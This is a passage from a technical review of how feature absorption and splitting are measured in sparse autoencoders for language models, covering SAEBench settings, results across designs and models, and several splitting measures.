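| Settings listed in the SAEBench paper | Both other latents count | 0.37 |
| The same, with a cosine threshold that removes the weaker latent | One other latent counts | 0.33 |
| Settings reported by Dalili and Mahdavi | The others supply at most 35% of the projection, below the required 40% | 0 |
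| Full absorption | The main latent fired | Not counted |
| Original rate | The main latent fired | Not counted |

The 40% requirement also makes the score jump. If the stronger of the two other latents supplied 3.5 instead of 3, and both passed the cosine threshold, their combined share would reach exactly 40% and the score would go from 0 to 0.40. A word that meets the requirement scores at least $0.4/1.4$, even if the main latent supplies nearly the whole projection, so no word can score between 0 and about 0.29. The stricter settings remove the noise from unrelated latents, but they also give a score of 0 to milder cases of partial absorption.

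According to *SAE Bench*, the PyPI documentation for version 0.6.0 of the software, the default settings match the paper's. But an output file from April 2025 on Hugging Face suggests that the software was using stricter settings. The file covers a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE's average absorption score is 0.052 and its full absorption rate is 0.037.

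The evidence is in the results for individual letters. When all the main latents are inactive, $C_M$ is 0. Without filters, a case of full absorption would then score exactly 1, because the fraction becomes $C_A / C_A$, so a letter's average score could never be lower than its full absorption rate. In the file, it is lower for six letters (A, B, E, Q, V and Z). For V, the software recorded four cases of full absorption among 795 words but an average score of exactly 0. Without filters, an average of 0 would also require that almost no unrelated latent made even a small positive contribution on any of those words.

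Cosine thresholds of 0.1 for the score and 0.025 for full absorption would explain the mismatch. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.05 could then produce a case of full absorption without counting towards the score. Dalili and Mahdavi report these thresholds, so the thresholds probably describe the software better than the table in the SAEBench paper does. The saved configuration can't confirm this, because it records the F1 threshold of 0.03 but none of the settings for absorbing latents. It is also unclear which values the plots in the SAEBench paper use.

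The developers keep a frozen copy of the code for researchers who want to repeat the paper's experiments. Comparing scores from different papers is riskier, because one paper may report the average fraction, another 1 minus that fraction and a third the full absorption rate, and an SAE can score quite differently on each. Dalili and Mahdavi tested a published ReLU SAE for Mistral-7B and found an average fraction of 66.1% but a full absorption rate of 17.0%. Much of the letters' direction lay outside the main latents, but those latents were seldom inactive in the way that full absorption requires. Duplicate latents may account for some of the gap.

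The average of 0.052 also hides large differences between letters. The scores range from 0 for V and Z to 0.21 for C, and their standard deviation is as large as their mean, so the average is of little use to someone who wants to use this SAE's latent for C. The average in the Hugging Face file gives each letter equal weight, so the 103 words for X count as much as the 2,860 for S.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

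Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, as with the original absorption rate. Comparing designs at a single L0 is therefore unreliable, because a new design can appear to reduce absorption merely by letting more latents fire. They recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing it with baselines trained in the same way. Higher L0 also improves reconstruction, but lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret, so they suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

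Absorption worsened in every design as the width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The comparison averages results over L0 values between 40 and 200. The designs had different spreads of L0 values within that range, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of width than about the ranking of designs. All the SAEs also trained on the same number of tokens, so the wider ones had fewer tokens per latent.

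Absorption also rose with width in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which the team did not train itself. Their widths run from about 16,000 to a million, and the pattern held for both Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B. Reconstruction and the scores for automatic descriptions improved over the same range, so a developer who relied on those two measures would choose the widest dictionary despite its greater absorption.

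Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting causes the decline and that nested dictionaries protect Matryoshka SAEs from it. This explanation fits the results, but the benchmark does not test it directly.

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption at a width of 65,000, and the team reports that such hierarchical designs lead by 30 to 40% on absorption and one other evaluation. Their advantage across the suite was clearest at L0 values from 40 to 200. Above 200, they were often no better than other designs.

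The ranking by reconstruction was quite different. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, with Matryoshka fifth of the seven. P-anneal SAEs had less absorption than Gated SAEs throughout but reconstructed less well. This pattern is expected if absorption helps SAEs reconstruct well at a low L0, as the derivation from the training loss implies. But more absorption did not always come with better reconstruction, since ReLU SAEs were worst on both measures.

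A low absorption score should prompt a check for dead latents, which never fire on any input. In the beta version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues then switched to a better training method, and the new ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. After some inspection, the team attributed the earlier result to a large number of dead latents. A dead latent cannot absorb anything, and an SAE with many of them is in effect much narrower than its stated width.

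The amount of training could distort a comparison in a similar way. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) propose an SAE that lets more latents fire on complex texts, and they compare some of its results with the published SAEBench baselines. They trained it on 250,000 activation vectors, one from the end of each text, while the baselines were trained on 500 million tokens. They present this as a sign of efficiency, which is fair for reconstruction but would be less safe for absorption, because an SAE with so little training may not yet have learned the single-word latents that cause most absorption.

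### Different patterns in smaller models

Karvonen and colleagues report similar reconstruction trends in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, but substantially different patterns in the evaluations that use labelled concepts, including absorption. For example, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on Pythia-160M in the evaluation that removes gender from a classifier of professions. They attribute the differences to small models representing spelling, professions and similar concepts less robustly, which makes a probe a weaker standard for judging the SAE. They therefore base their main conclusions on Gemma 2 2B and acknowledge that the metrics themselves may depend on model size.

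Results on GPT-2 small, which is roughly Pythia's size, differ even more from the Gemma results. Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE whose basic units are groups of directions. As baselines, they trained TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the same data, each with about 25,000 latents. The table gives the average absorption score and then full absorption, both averaged over three training runs.

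| Design | L0 of 60 | L0 of 120 | L0 of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6% / 22.0% | 21.7% / 22.8% | 23.1% / 17.8% |
| BatchTopK | 9.1% / 14.8% | 25.3% / 21.4% | 32.4% / 28.1% |
| Matryoshka | 17.9% / 19.3% | 37.5% / 35.0% | 52.1% / 46.6% |

Matryoshka SAEs have the highest average score at every L0, although they had the least absorption on Gemma 2 2B. The average score rises with L0 in all three designs, whereas SAEBench found that it falls. Width has no consistent effect. At an L0 of 120, the average score for BatchTopK falls from 31.7% to 14.5% as the width grows from about 12,000 to 49,000, while TopK has its highest score at the middle width.

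The two outputs sometimes give conflicting results within this study. At an L0 of 60, TopK does better than Matryoshka on the average score but worse on full absorption. As L0 rises from 60 to 240, TopK's average score doubles while its full absorption declines.

The reversal could come from the different model and layer, from settings for absorbing latents that may not match those behind the SAEBench plots, or from the source of the Matryoshka SAEs, a team that was using them as baselines for its own design. These results don't refute the findings on Gemma 2 2B, which cover many more SAEs, but they do mean we can't assume that Matryoshka SAEs lead, or that a higher L0 helps, on a model where nobody has measured either.

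### Coverage and the lack of a single score

Karvonen and colleagues say that a basic limit of such evaluations is the small number of labelled concepts. In the Hugging Face file, each of the 26 letters has a single main latent, so the score covers only 26 of 32,768 latents as detectors, fewer than one in a thousand, and all 26 detect the same kind of property. The team classes absorption as a diagnostic test rather than a practical task, so a good score is a reason to expect reliable detectors but does not show that the SAE is useful for any practical task.

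The baselines also cover only one layer of each of two models. The Gemma Scope results add more layers and a larger model, but they cover only one SAE design. Karvonen and colleagues note that numerical scores may miss what researchers learn by studying individual latents closely.

SAEBench advises against combining its eight evaluations into a single score. The evaluations differ in scale and noise, and any set of weights would be arbitrary. A user who needs accurate reconstruction at a low L0 has reason to prefer BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, while one who needs a latent to fire on every case of a concept has reason to prefer Matryoshka, and an overall ranking would hide that difference.

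## Measuring splitting

Both absorption scores depend on finding all of a letter's main latents, including those that a split has divided the letter between. Chanin and colleagues found the harmless split between lower-case "l" and capital "L" in a layer 0 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. The general direction is present only as a component of each specific latent's decoder direction. If the language model computes with the general concept, the dictionary has no latent for something the model uses. Whether a split is a fault therefore depends on the model as well as the dictionary, but most measures of splitting examine only the dictionary.

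### Counting latents with a sparse probe

The label-based measure is the rule used to find main latents in the original absorption rate. Chanin and colleagues train $k$-sparse probes for a letter, increasing $k$ from 1 to 15, and count a split whenever adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

For the letter L in the SAE above, the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08, and every later one adds less than 0.01. For N, every latent after the first adds less than 0.01. The splits the team inspected typically raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well, and 0.03 is the middle of that range. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, splits were more common at low L0.

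This rule uses only one SAE, so it can't show whether a narrower SAE had a single latent for the letter. It counts how many latents are needed to detect the letter well, and that number can exceed one even if the latents don't divide the concept cleanly. For example, combining two unreliable latents that miss different words also raises F1.

The rule can also miss the most extreme splitting. Suppose 1,000 words start with S and the SAE has a separate latent for each word but none for the letter. The best single latent has an F1 of about 0.002, and each further latent adds about the same amount. No increase comes near 0.03, so the rule detects no split. One safeguard is to treat a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4, as *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) does.

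The threshold also affects the absorption scores, because a latent that passes it joins the main latents. Suppose the first latent for a letter has perfect precision and fires on 90% of the letter's words, which gives an F1 of 0.947. The table shows what happens when a second latent covers some of the remaining words, also with perfect precision.

| Words covered by the second latent | F1 of both together | Gain | Treatment |
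|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.980 | 0.032 | Joins the main latents; its words cannot count as absorbed |
| 5% | 0.974 | 0.027 | Stays outside; its words can count as absorbed |

In the second row, the main latent does not fire on 5% of the words, and another latent supplies the letter's direction. If this other latent passes the tests for cosine similarity and ablation effect, the original absorption rate rises by up to five percentage points. The SAEBench score can also count its contribution as absorption. Yet the two rows describe the same kind of split and differ only in its size. Absorption can also be mistaken for splitting, because a latent that absorbs a large group of words can pass the threshold and become a main latent.

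Bussmann and colleagues applied both measures to SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, a BatchTopK SAE needed three latents per letter on average, and a Matryoshka SAE needed one. The absorption rate was 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE and 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE. Overlooked splits are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because the BatchTopK SAE already had more main latents that could fire on each word.

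### Similar directions within one dictionary

A measure without labels can cover the whole dictionary instead of 26 letters. The simplest takes each latent's decoder direction $d_i$, finds the most similar other direction in the same SAE, and averages the result over all $m$ latents:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq i}\;\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

The metric takes only the decoder as input and returns a single number. Bussmann and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of composition, where one latent represents a combination of independent concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate composition with coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, can represent every combination, but two must fire for each object, such as a blue square. If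 there are instead nine latents, one per combination, only one must fire, so a sparsity penalty favours the larger set.

The same nine latents also fit the description of splitting, because "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" have replaced a single "blue" latent. A calculation shows that similarity between directions cannot distinguish the two. The table is for perpendicular features of equal strength, and its last column gives the share of the second latent's firings on which the first also fires.

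| Pair of latents | Decoder directions, before scaling | Cosine similarity | Overlap in firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful parent and child | $p$ and $c$ | 0 | 100% |
| Parent and child with full absorption | $p$ and $p+c$ | 0.71 | 0% |
| Algebra and geometry, each containing mathematics | $m+a$ and $m+g$ | 0.5 | 0% |
| Blue square and blue circle | $b+s$ and $b+r$ | 0.5 | 0% |
| Two latents that share one direction and divide its cases | $p$ and $p$ | 1 | 0% |

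Absorption also raises the average. In a toy model with known features, Bussmann and colleagues found that absorption caused high similarity between parent and child latents in a standard SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs scored substantially lower than the other designs. This is good evidence that their latents overlap less, but it does not identify which distortion they avoid. Some overlap may also be faithful, if the model stores related concepts in similar directions. A wider dictionary gives every latent more possible neighbours, so the comparison is fair only between SAEs of equal width.

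### Masked similarity between activations

Masked cosine similarity measures how closely the activations of two latents, a candidate parent and a candidate child, agree on the tokens in a text sample where the child fires. Cao and colleagues trace it to 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues. The measure is asymmetric because swapping parent and child changes which tokens are included. Bussmann and colleagues use a variant that also scales by the latents' maximum activations, to reduce the influence of weak firings.

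Cao and colleagues tried four versions, with and without scaling and with either graded or on/off activations. The on/off version without scaling found the most convincing pairs by their own test, and the scaled version with graded activations found the fewest. The best version amounts to a simple count. If the parent fires on a share $q$ of the child's tokens, the cosine similarity of the on/off values is $\sqrt{q}$, so it ranks pairs in the same order as

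$$\text{activation coverage} = \frac{\text{tokens on which both fire}}{\text{tokens on which the child fires}}$$

Coverage can be high even without a hierarchy. In one SAE, latent 3098 fires on 20% of test tokens with no clear meaning, and it has perfect coverage of many latents that are more specific because it is active so often. In another SAE, latent 1343 fires on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". It appears to be the parent of latent 15275, which fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", because it also fires weakly on those words.

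Low coverage is ambiguous too, because absorption, splitting and composition all give zero in the table above. Within one dictionary, the measure can therefore find hierarchies that the SAE has preserved, but it misses those that splitting or full absorption has removed. Detecting the removed ones requires a parent from a narrower SAE. Bussmann and colleagues examined such a case in a small model trained on children's stories. A latent in an SAE of width 300 fired on words for females, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". The corresponding latent at width 1,000 did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents.

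### Tree SAE and its scores

To exclude false pairs like the one between time and politics, Cao and colleagues add a condition on directions. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and take its weight vector $d^*$ as the child concept's true direction. With $d_c$ and $d_p$ as the decoder directions of child and parent, the pair's score is

$$S = \min(d^*\cdot d_c,\; d^*\cdot d_p)$$

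A pair scores well only if both latents help to reconstruct the child concept. The political latent scores low with the time latent as its parent, while two latents for specific times score high. This condition is not enough on its own, because among the closest matches to the probe for a "Monday" latent, a latent for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" ranks above the proper parent. Cao and colleagues therefore require both high coverage and a high score.

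Their Tree SAE builds these conditions into training. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires. The loss also requires nested reconstructions, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training periodically moves inactive latents to parents that need more children.

Cao and colleagues compared tree SAEs with TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another. All had about 24,600 latents and used layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The study measured splitting with the F1 rule on first letters, and composition by average nearest-neighbour similarity. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs. They also had the best composition scores, with Matryoshka slightly ahead. Matching pursuit SAEs were worse than TopK on all three measures, although they reconstructed best.

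The result for Matryoshka SAEs conflicts with Dalili and Mahdavi's, who found more absorption in them than in TopK SAEs on the same model at nearly the same width. It is therefore unclear how the designs rank on GPT-2 small.

Dead latents can also lower a splitting score, as they lowered absorption scores in the beta version of SAEBench. Cao and colleagues say that Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other designs do.

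Cao and colleagues also counted how many parent–child pairs met both of their conditions, and Tree SAEs did far better than the others. Part of that advantage comes from the training, which enforces one condition and encourages the other. Some pairs in the tree still violated the condition on directions.

### Matching and stitching dictionaries of different widths

Splitting is a change between a narrow SAE and a wider one, so the most direct test compares the two. A basic version finds the nearest counterpart in one SAE for each decoder direction in the other. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, did this with SAEs of 2,048 and 8,192 latents, trained on a model that generates chemical structures. The average similarity was above 0.92 in early layers, and fewer latents had a good match in deeper layers. They compare this drop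 in matches to the refinement of broad concepts into subtypes. But SAEs of different widths also come from separate training runs, and latents can fail to match for that reason alone.

SAE stitching, which Leask and colleagues introduced, also tests what a latent contributes to the reconstruction. The inputs are two SAEs of different widths, trained on the same layer, and the procedure has three steps:

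1. For each latent in the wide SAE, find its highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the narrow SAE. Below a threshold it is a novel latent, and above the threshold a reconstruction latent.
2. Add the novel latents to the narrow SAE one at a time and record the reconstruction error.
3. Link every reconstruction latent to all the narrow SAE's latents above the threshold, and exchange each linked group for its counterpart.

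Adding a latent to the stitched SAE should reduce the error if the latent carries new information and increase it if the latent duplicates existing information, because the SAE then adds the same direction twice. Leask and colleagues used this effect to choose their thresholds of 0.7 for SAEs on GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. The difference is large enough that a threshold from one model cannot simply be reused on another.

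Of the 1,536 latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. Adding these latents to the narrow SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrow SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fires, the narrow SAE's error was 3.29 and the wide one's was 2.52. On other inputs the errors were 2.70 and 2.23, a smaller gap. Widening an SAE therefore adds missing concepts as well as splitting existing ones, and counting latents alone does not distinguish the two.

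Exchanging linked groups lowered L0 on average, as expected if the wide SAE encodes similar information with fewer active latents. The effect on the error is less clear, because the main text reports an average improvement while an appendix caption reports that exchanges generally increased the error.

The links can also distinguish splitting from composition, which nearest-neighbour similarity cannot do. A concept has split when one narrow latent links to several wide ones. Leask and colleagues interpret the reverse pattern, one wide latent linked to several narrow ones, as a sign of composition, and they found cases of both. The distinction is unreliable near the similarity threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a "blue square" latent made of equal parts links to both "blue" and "square", because its similarity to each is 0.71. If its direction is $0.8b + 0.6s$ instead, it links only to "blue"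 and looks like part of a split.

Differences between training runs are a smaller problem here. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7. The other 6% or so would appear novel without any change in width, far fewer than the 43% above.

### Decomposing latents with meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues also tested whether a wide SAE's latents divide into simpler parts. They used a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, to express each direction as a sum of a few meta-latents. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, and they trained it on the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small. About four meta-latents were active per direction.

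A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check whether these decompositions are meaningful, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from the ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse.

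Leask and colleagues conclude that many latents in wide SAEs are compositions of simpler ones. In some cases, absorption would give the same result. The "Einstein" latent contains a meta-latent for words with a capital E, as one would expect if it had absorbed a first-letter feature, and a "rugby" latent likewise contains one for words that start with R. Alternatively, the model may store Einstein as a separate feature whose direction happens to overlap with those for science and Germany. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the remaining 45% could include considerable content specific to each latent.

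Because of these findings, Leask and colleagues doubt that any width yields a complete dictionary of indivisible concepts. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that best suits the task. Their evidence comes from two models and does not include very large SAEs.

### The Atomic Interpretable Unit framework

A measure of splitting needs some standard for how finely a dictionary should divide concepts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from the goal that each latent should correspond to one concept and each concept to one latent. They derive five criteria for a set of what they call atomic interpretable units:

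- **Non-redundancy:** no two latents represent the same concept.
- **Completeness:** every concept has a latent.
- **Monosemanticity:** no latent mixes unrelated concepts.
- **No dead units:** every latent is in use.
- **Per-input sparsity:** few latents fire on any one input, so that people can read the explanation.

Applying the criteria requires a list of concepts at a chosen level of detail. Separate latents for algebra and geometry are correct if the list contains both, but a fault if it contains only mathematics. If an SAE has more latents than the list has concepts, some latents must be dead or several must share a concept. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so Zhang and Wang rely on indirect measures.

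Zhang and Wang's main change is to examine the most influential latents separately. A latent's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation, and its mean dominance is the average over inputs. The ten most frequently active latents supply a median of 7.8% of the activation, even though each SAE has thousands of latents. An average that weights every latent equally can therefore hide faults in the most influential ones. Zhang and Wang divide each SAE's latents into quarters by mean dominance and score each quarter.

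A test called DAME is meant to detect latents that mix concepts. A language model writes a short explanation of a latent from the passages that activate it most strongly. The model then receives three new passages, with strong, medium and weak activations, and must rank them by activation using only the explanation. The score is the share of trials in which it ranks all three correctly, and guessing would give about 17%.

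Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% and the rest scored 64.1%. The dominant latents did worse in 65% of the SAEs. The deficit was 5.9 points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for TopK, while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant deficit, perhaps because their settings produced a high L0. The overall difference is small, and a low score can also mean that a coherent concept is hard to describe in 15 words. However, the average deficit persisted with longer explanations, with other language models as explainer and judge, and after matching latents by how often they fire.

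Redundancy is more relevant to splitting. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. They checked the measure on about 95,000 pairs of latents. Pairs with more similar directions tended to have more similar explanations, but the rank correlation was only 0.42. The threshold also excludes many splits. In the idealised table above, "algebra" and "geometry" have a similarity of 0.5, so they don't count as redundant. A parent and child with full absorption do count, because their similarity is 0.71.

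In some redundant pairs, the two latents have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoders, and fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, for example, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same word, "aim", by a similar amount, and the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. These similar effects are stronger evidence of duplication than similar directions alone.

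Zhang and Wang distinguish sharding from absorption partly by where the latents fire. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fire in largely separate places, which they associate with sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent fires mostly within the other's range, which they regard as compatible with absorption. But under full absorption the parent does not fire wherever the child does, so the two also fire in separate places. Their encoder rows, $p - c$ and $c$ in the earlier derivation, also differ. A pair with full absorption can therefore look like sharding, with similar decoder directions, different encoder rows and separate firing. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the second latent also represents a more specific concept.

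## Absorption measured on concepts other than spelling

Nearly all measurements of absorption use first letters as the test concept because they are unusually easy to label and test. Several 2026 studies applied absorption metrics to other concepts, and the scores did not always mean what they mean for first letters.

### Capitalisation

In August 2026, Jakub Dvořák (kubadvorak) ran a projection test and the ablation test on Gemma Scope SAEs for simple properties of tokens, including whether a word is capitalised. On Gemma 2 2B, first-letter absorption fell as L0 rose, as usual, from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. The curve for last letters had the same shape, so absorption is not limited to first letters.

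Capitalisation gave a different result. The projection test counts a token if one latent outside the main ones dominates the contribution to the concept's direction.

| Test | Capitalisation | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.12 (130 tokens) | 0.03 for random directions, 0.53 for spelling |
| Ablation, Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 727 tokens | |
| Ablation, Gemma 2 9B | 0 of 273 tokens | 0.045 for spelling at the same layer and L0 |

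The projection result is only slightly above chance. It amounts to about 16 tokens, compared with about four for random directions, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

The zeros from ablation are harder to dismiss. Gemma 2 9B identifies capitalised words with 91% accuracy, so it can do the task, and the spelling result shows that the test works at that layer. When Dvořák lowered the model's accuracy on first letters to about 90%, by changing the number of solved examples in the prompt and corrupting some of them, ablation still found absorption rates of about 0.017 to 0.035. If capitalisation had a rate of 0.017, the chance of finding no cases in 273 independent tokens would be only about 1%.

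Dvořák concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption relative to ablation. But ablation may under-report it, because it misses absorption that several latents share, and Dvořák considers it plausible that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents. The disagreement between the two tests on this concept therefore does not establish which one is right.

Ablation rates also depend on how well the model does the task. For first letters, the rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection result stayed at about 0.60. Comparing ablation rates between an easy concept and a hard one can therefore mislead.

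Dvořák acknowledges that the study is small. Capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough tokens; the others had between 9 and 33. The experiments cover one model family and one kind of SAE, and include no case where trusting the projection result would have misled a user.

### Families of words with few members

Dalili and Mahdavi extended the SAEBench score to ten families of words, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They took the members from ordinary text, trained a probe to recognise each family in GPT-2's activations, and kept the thresholds from the first-letter task. The table gives the average absorption score at an L0 of 120, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

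| Design | First letters | Word families |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% ± 3.0 | 52.7% ± 18.0 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% ± 2.3 | 55.2% ± 1.4 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% ± 3.5 | 46.4% ± 3.6 |
| Subspace-aware | 11.3% ± 0.9 | 23.9% ± 4.4 |

Among the three standard designs, Matryoshka SAEs have the worst score on letters and the best on families. The ranking on families is uncertain, because TopK's results varied between runs by far more than the gap between designs. At an L0 of 240, TopK had a lower average than Matryoshka. We can't assume that a ranking from spelling holds for families, but these results don't establish a reliable ranking for families either.

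The thresholds also work differently for small families. Suppose a "weekday" latent fires on every weekday except Monday, and a "Monday" latent supplies the missing direction. Chanin and colleagues found the same fault with "short". If the seven days are equally common and both latents have perfect precision, the "weekday" latent has an F1 of 0.92. Adding the "Monday" latent raises it to 1, a gain of 0.08, which exceeds the threshold of 0.03. The "Monday" latent therefore joins the main latents, and its contribution cannot count as absorption.

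The same happens whenever the missing member accounts for more than about 6% of the family's cases. In a family of 16 equally common members, each accounts for 6.25%, so the score would miss the simplest form of absorption, in which one latent takes over one member. The score still detects this form for letters, because a single word is a tiny share of all the words that start with S. The high family scores probably come largely from other patterns, such as imprecise detectors, rare members or several latents that each supply part of the direction.

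The subspace-aware SAE has a further advantage in this comparison because its basic unit is a group of six directions, and Dalili and Mahdavi score each group as a whole. If one direction in a group represents weekdays in general and another represents Monday, the group fires even when only the Monday direction is active. Two separate latents with the same behaviour could score worse.

Results for smaller groups are consistent with this concern. Reducing the group size from six directions to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%. On first letters, where the researchers scored each direction separately, absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. But in a test that does not involve absorption, a classifier identified the family member with 86.2% accuracy from a single group, compared with 68.9% from up to six latents of the best standard SAE. The groups therefore keep useful information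 together, even if the absorption score exaggerates their lead.

### WordNet families and a reversed definition

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite fault. In its example, apples, bananas and pears lose their separate latents and share one "fruit" direction. In the spelling case, the specific latent fires and the general one does not.

Their theory predicts when this collapse reduces the cost of a representation. Let $v$ be the parent's direction, and let each child have the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $v$ and to each other. The number $\alpha$ controls how distinct the children are. When $k$ children are active, the activation vector is

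$$x = kv + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

Each active latent costs $\lambda$. With one latent per child, the reconstruction is exact and the total cost is $\lambda k$. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but loses the children's distinctive parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is therefore at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \geq \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 1.0 with two active children and 0.67 with four, so collapse becomes more favorable as more children occur together. With one active child there is no finite threshold, because a child latent is then just as sparse as a parent latent and reconstructs the input better.

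In this theory, the alternative to collapse is a dictionary with no general latent, in which every child latent contains the parent's direction, much as the "short" latent contains "starts with S". Such a dictionary is not faithful in the sense used in the spelling studies. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition differs from the one used in the spelling metric, and warn against applying results from one to the other.

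The formula matched the simulated transition to within 15% in all 30 settings. That check compared the losses of the two strategies numerically, so it mainly confirms the algebra. TopK SAEs trained on the same kind of data are a better test, and they switched strategies close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

The researchers had also preregistered a test on a language model, fixing the measure and the criterion for success in advance. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and 50 families of words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They recorded the most active latent for each word and measured absorption as the share of a family's words that had the family's most common top latent. Families with a higher threshold should show less absorption, so the researchers required a correlation between threshold and absorption of −0.6 or lower, but they found +0.41.

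Family size explains much of this failure. Even if every word has its own top latent, so that there is no collapse, the most common top latent accounts for one word out of $K$ (25% in a family of four and 10% in a family of ten). The researchers also used the family size $K$ in place of $k$ when estimating the threshold, and $K/(K-1)$ falls from 1.33 to 1.11 over the same range. Both quantities fall as families grow, so they can correlate positively without any absorption. Once the researchers subtracted the chance level of $1/K$, the correlations were close to zero. The test also fitted the theory poorly, because a single word normally activates one child and the formula predicts no collapse when $k = 1$.

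Zhang, Yuan and colleagues then developed a measure that examines the decoder instead of the most active latent. It takes the similarity between the SAE's decoder directions and the family's parent direction, and subtracts the average similarity for the children. They chose the details on one set of families, using the family's mean direction at layer 6 and its first principal component at layer 11. They then froze the method and applied it to new families. The correlations with the predicted threshold, controlling for family size, were:

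| Layer | Families used to develop the measure | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 |

As a control, they replaced each family's children with words from other families. None of 500 such replacements produced a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer ($p = 0.002$, the lowest value possible with 500 draws). The mean-based measure did not pass this control at layer 11 ($p = 0.108$), so the result at that layer depends on the choice of measure.

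The new families are good evidence that the pattern depends on real word families and not only on their size, but the control did not match word frequency or similarity of spelling. The estimated threshold and the decoder measure also both use the model's activations for the same words, so part of the correlation may reflect how tightly the model clusters a family, regardless of what the SAE has learned. An intervention also could not separate parents from children, because adding the parent direction or a child direction to the model's activations raised its preference for the parent category by the same amount. None of these results measures how often a general latent misses its cases, which anyone using it as a detector needs to know.

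### Absent latents and absorbed ones

A missed case is evidence of absorption only if another latent fires in its place. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined this on first letters with 36 SAEs from SAEBench trained on Gemma 2 2B. The correlation between each SAE's absorption rate and the share of words that its letter latents missed was only 0.15. When they counted only the misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired, the correlation was 0.95.

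The difference came from ReLU SAEs with a very low L0. These had no latent for the letter, so they missed many words without any other letter latent firing. A sparse probe will still select the best latents in such an SAE, however poor they are. The SAE can then receive a low absorption rate because it barely represents the letter. Anyone who reports a low rate should therefore also report the F1 score of the main latents.

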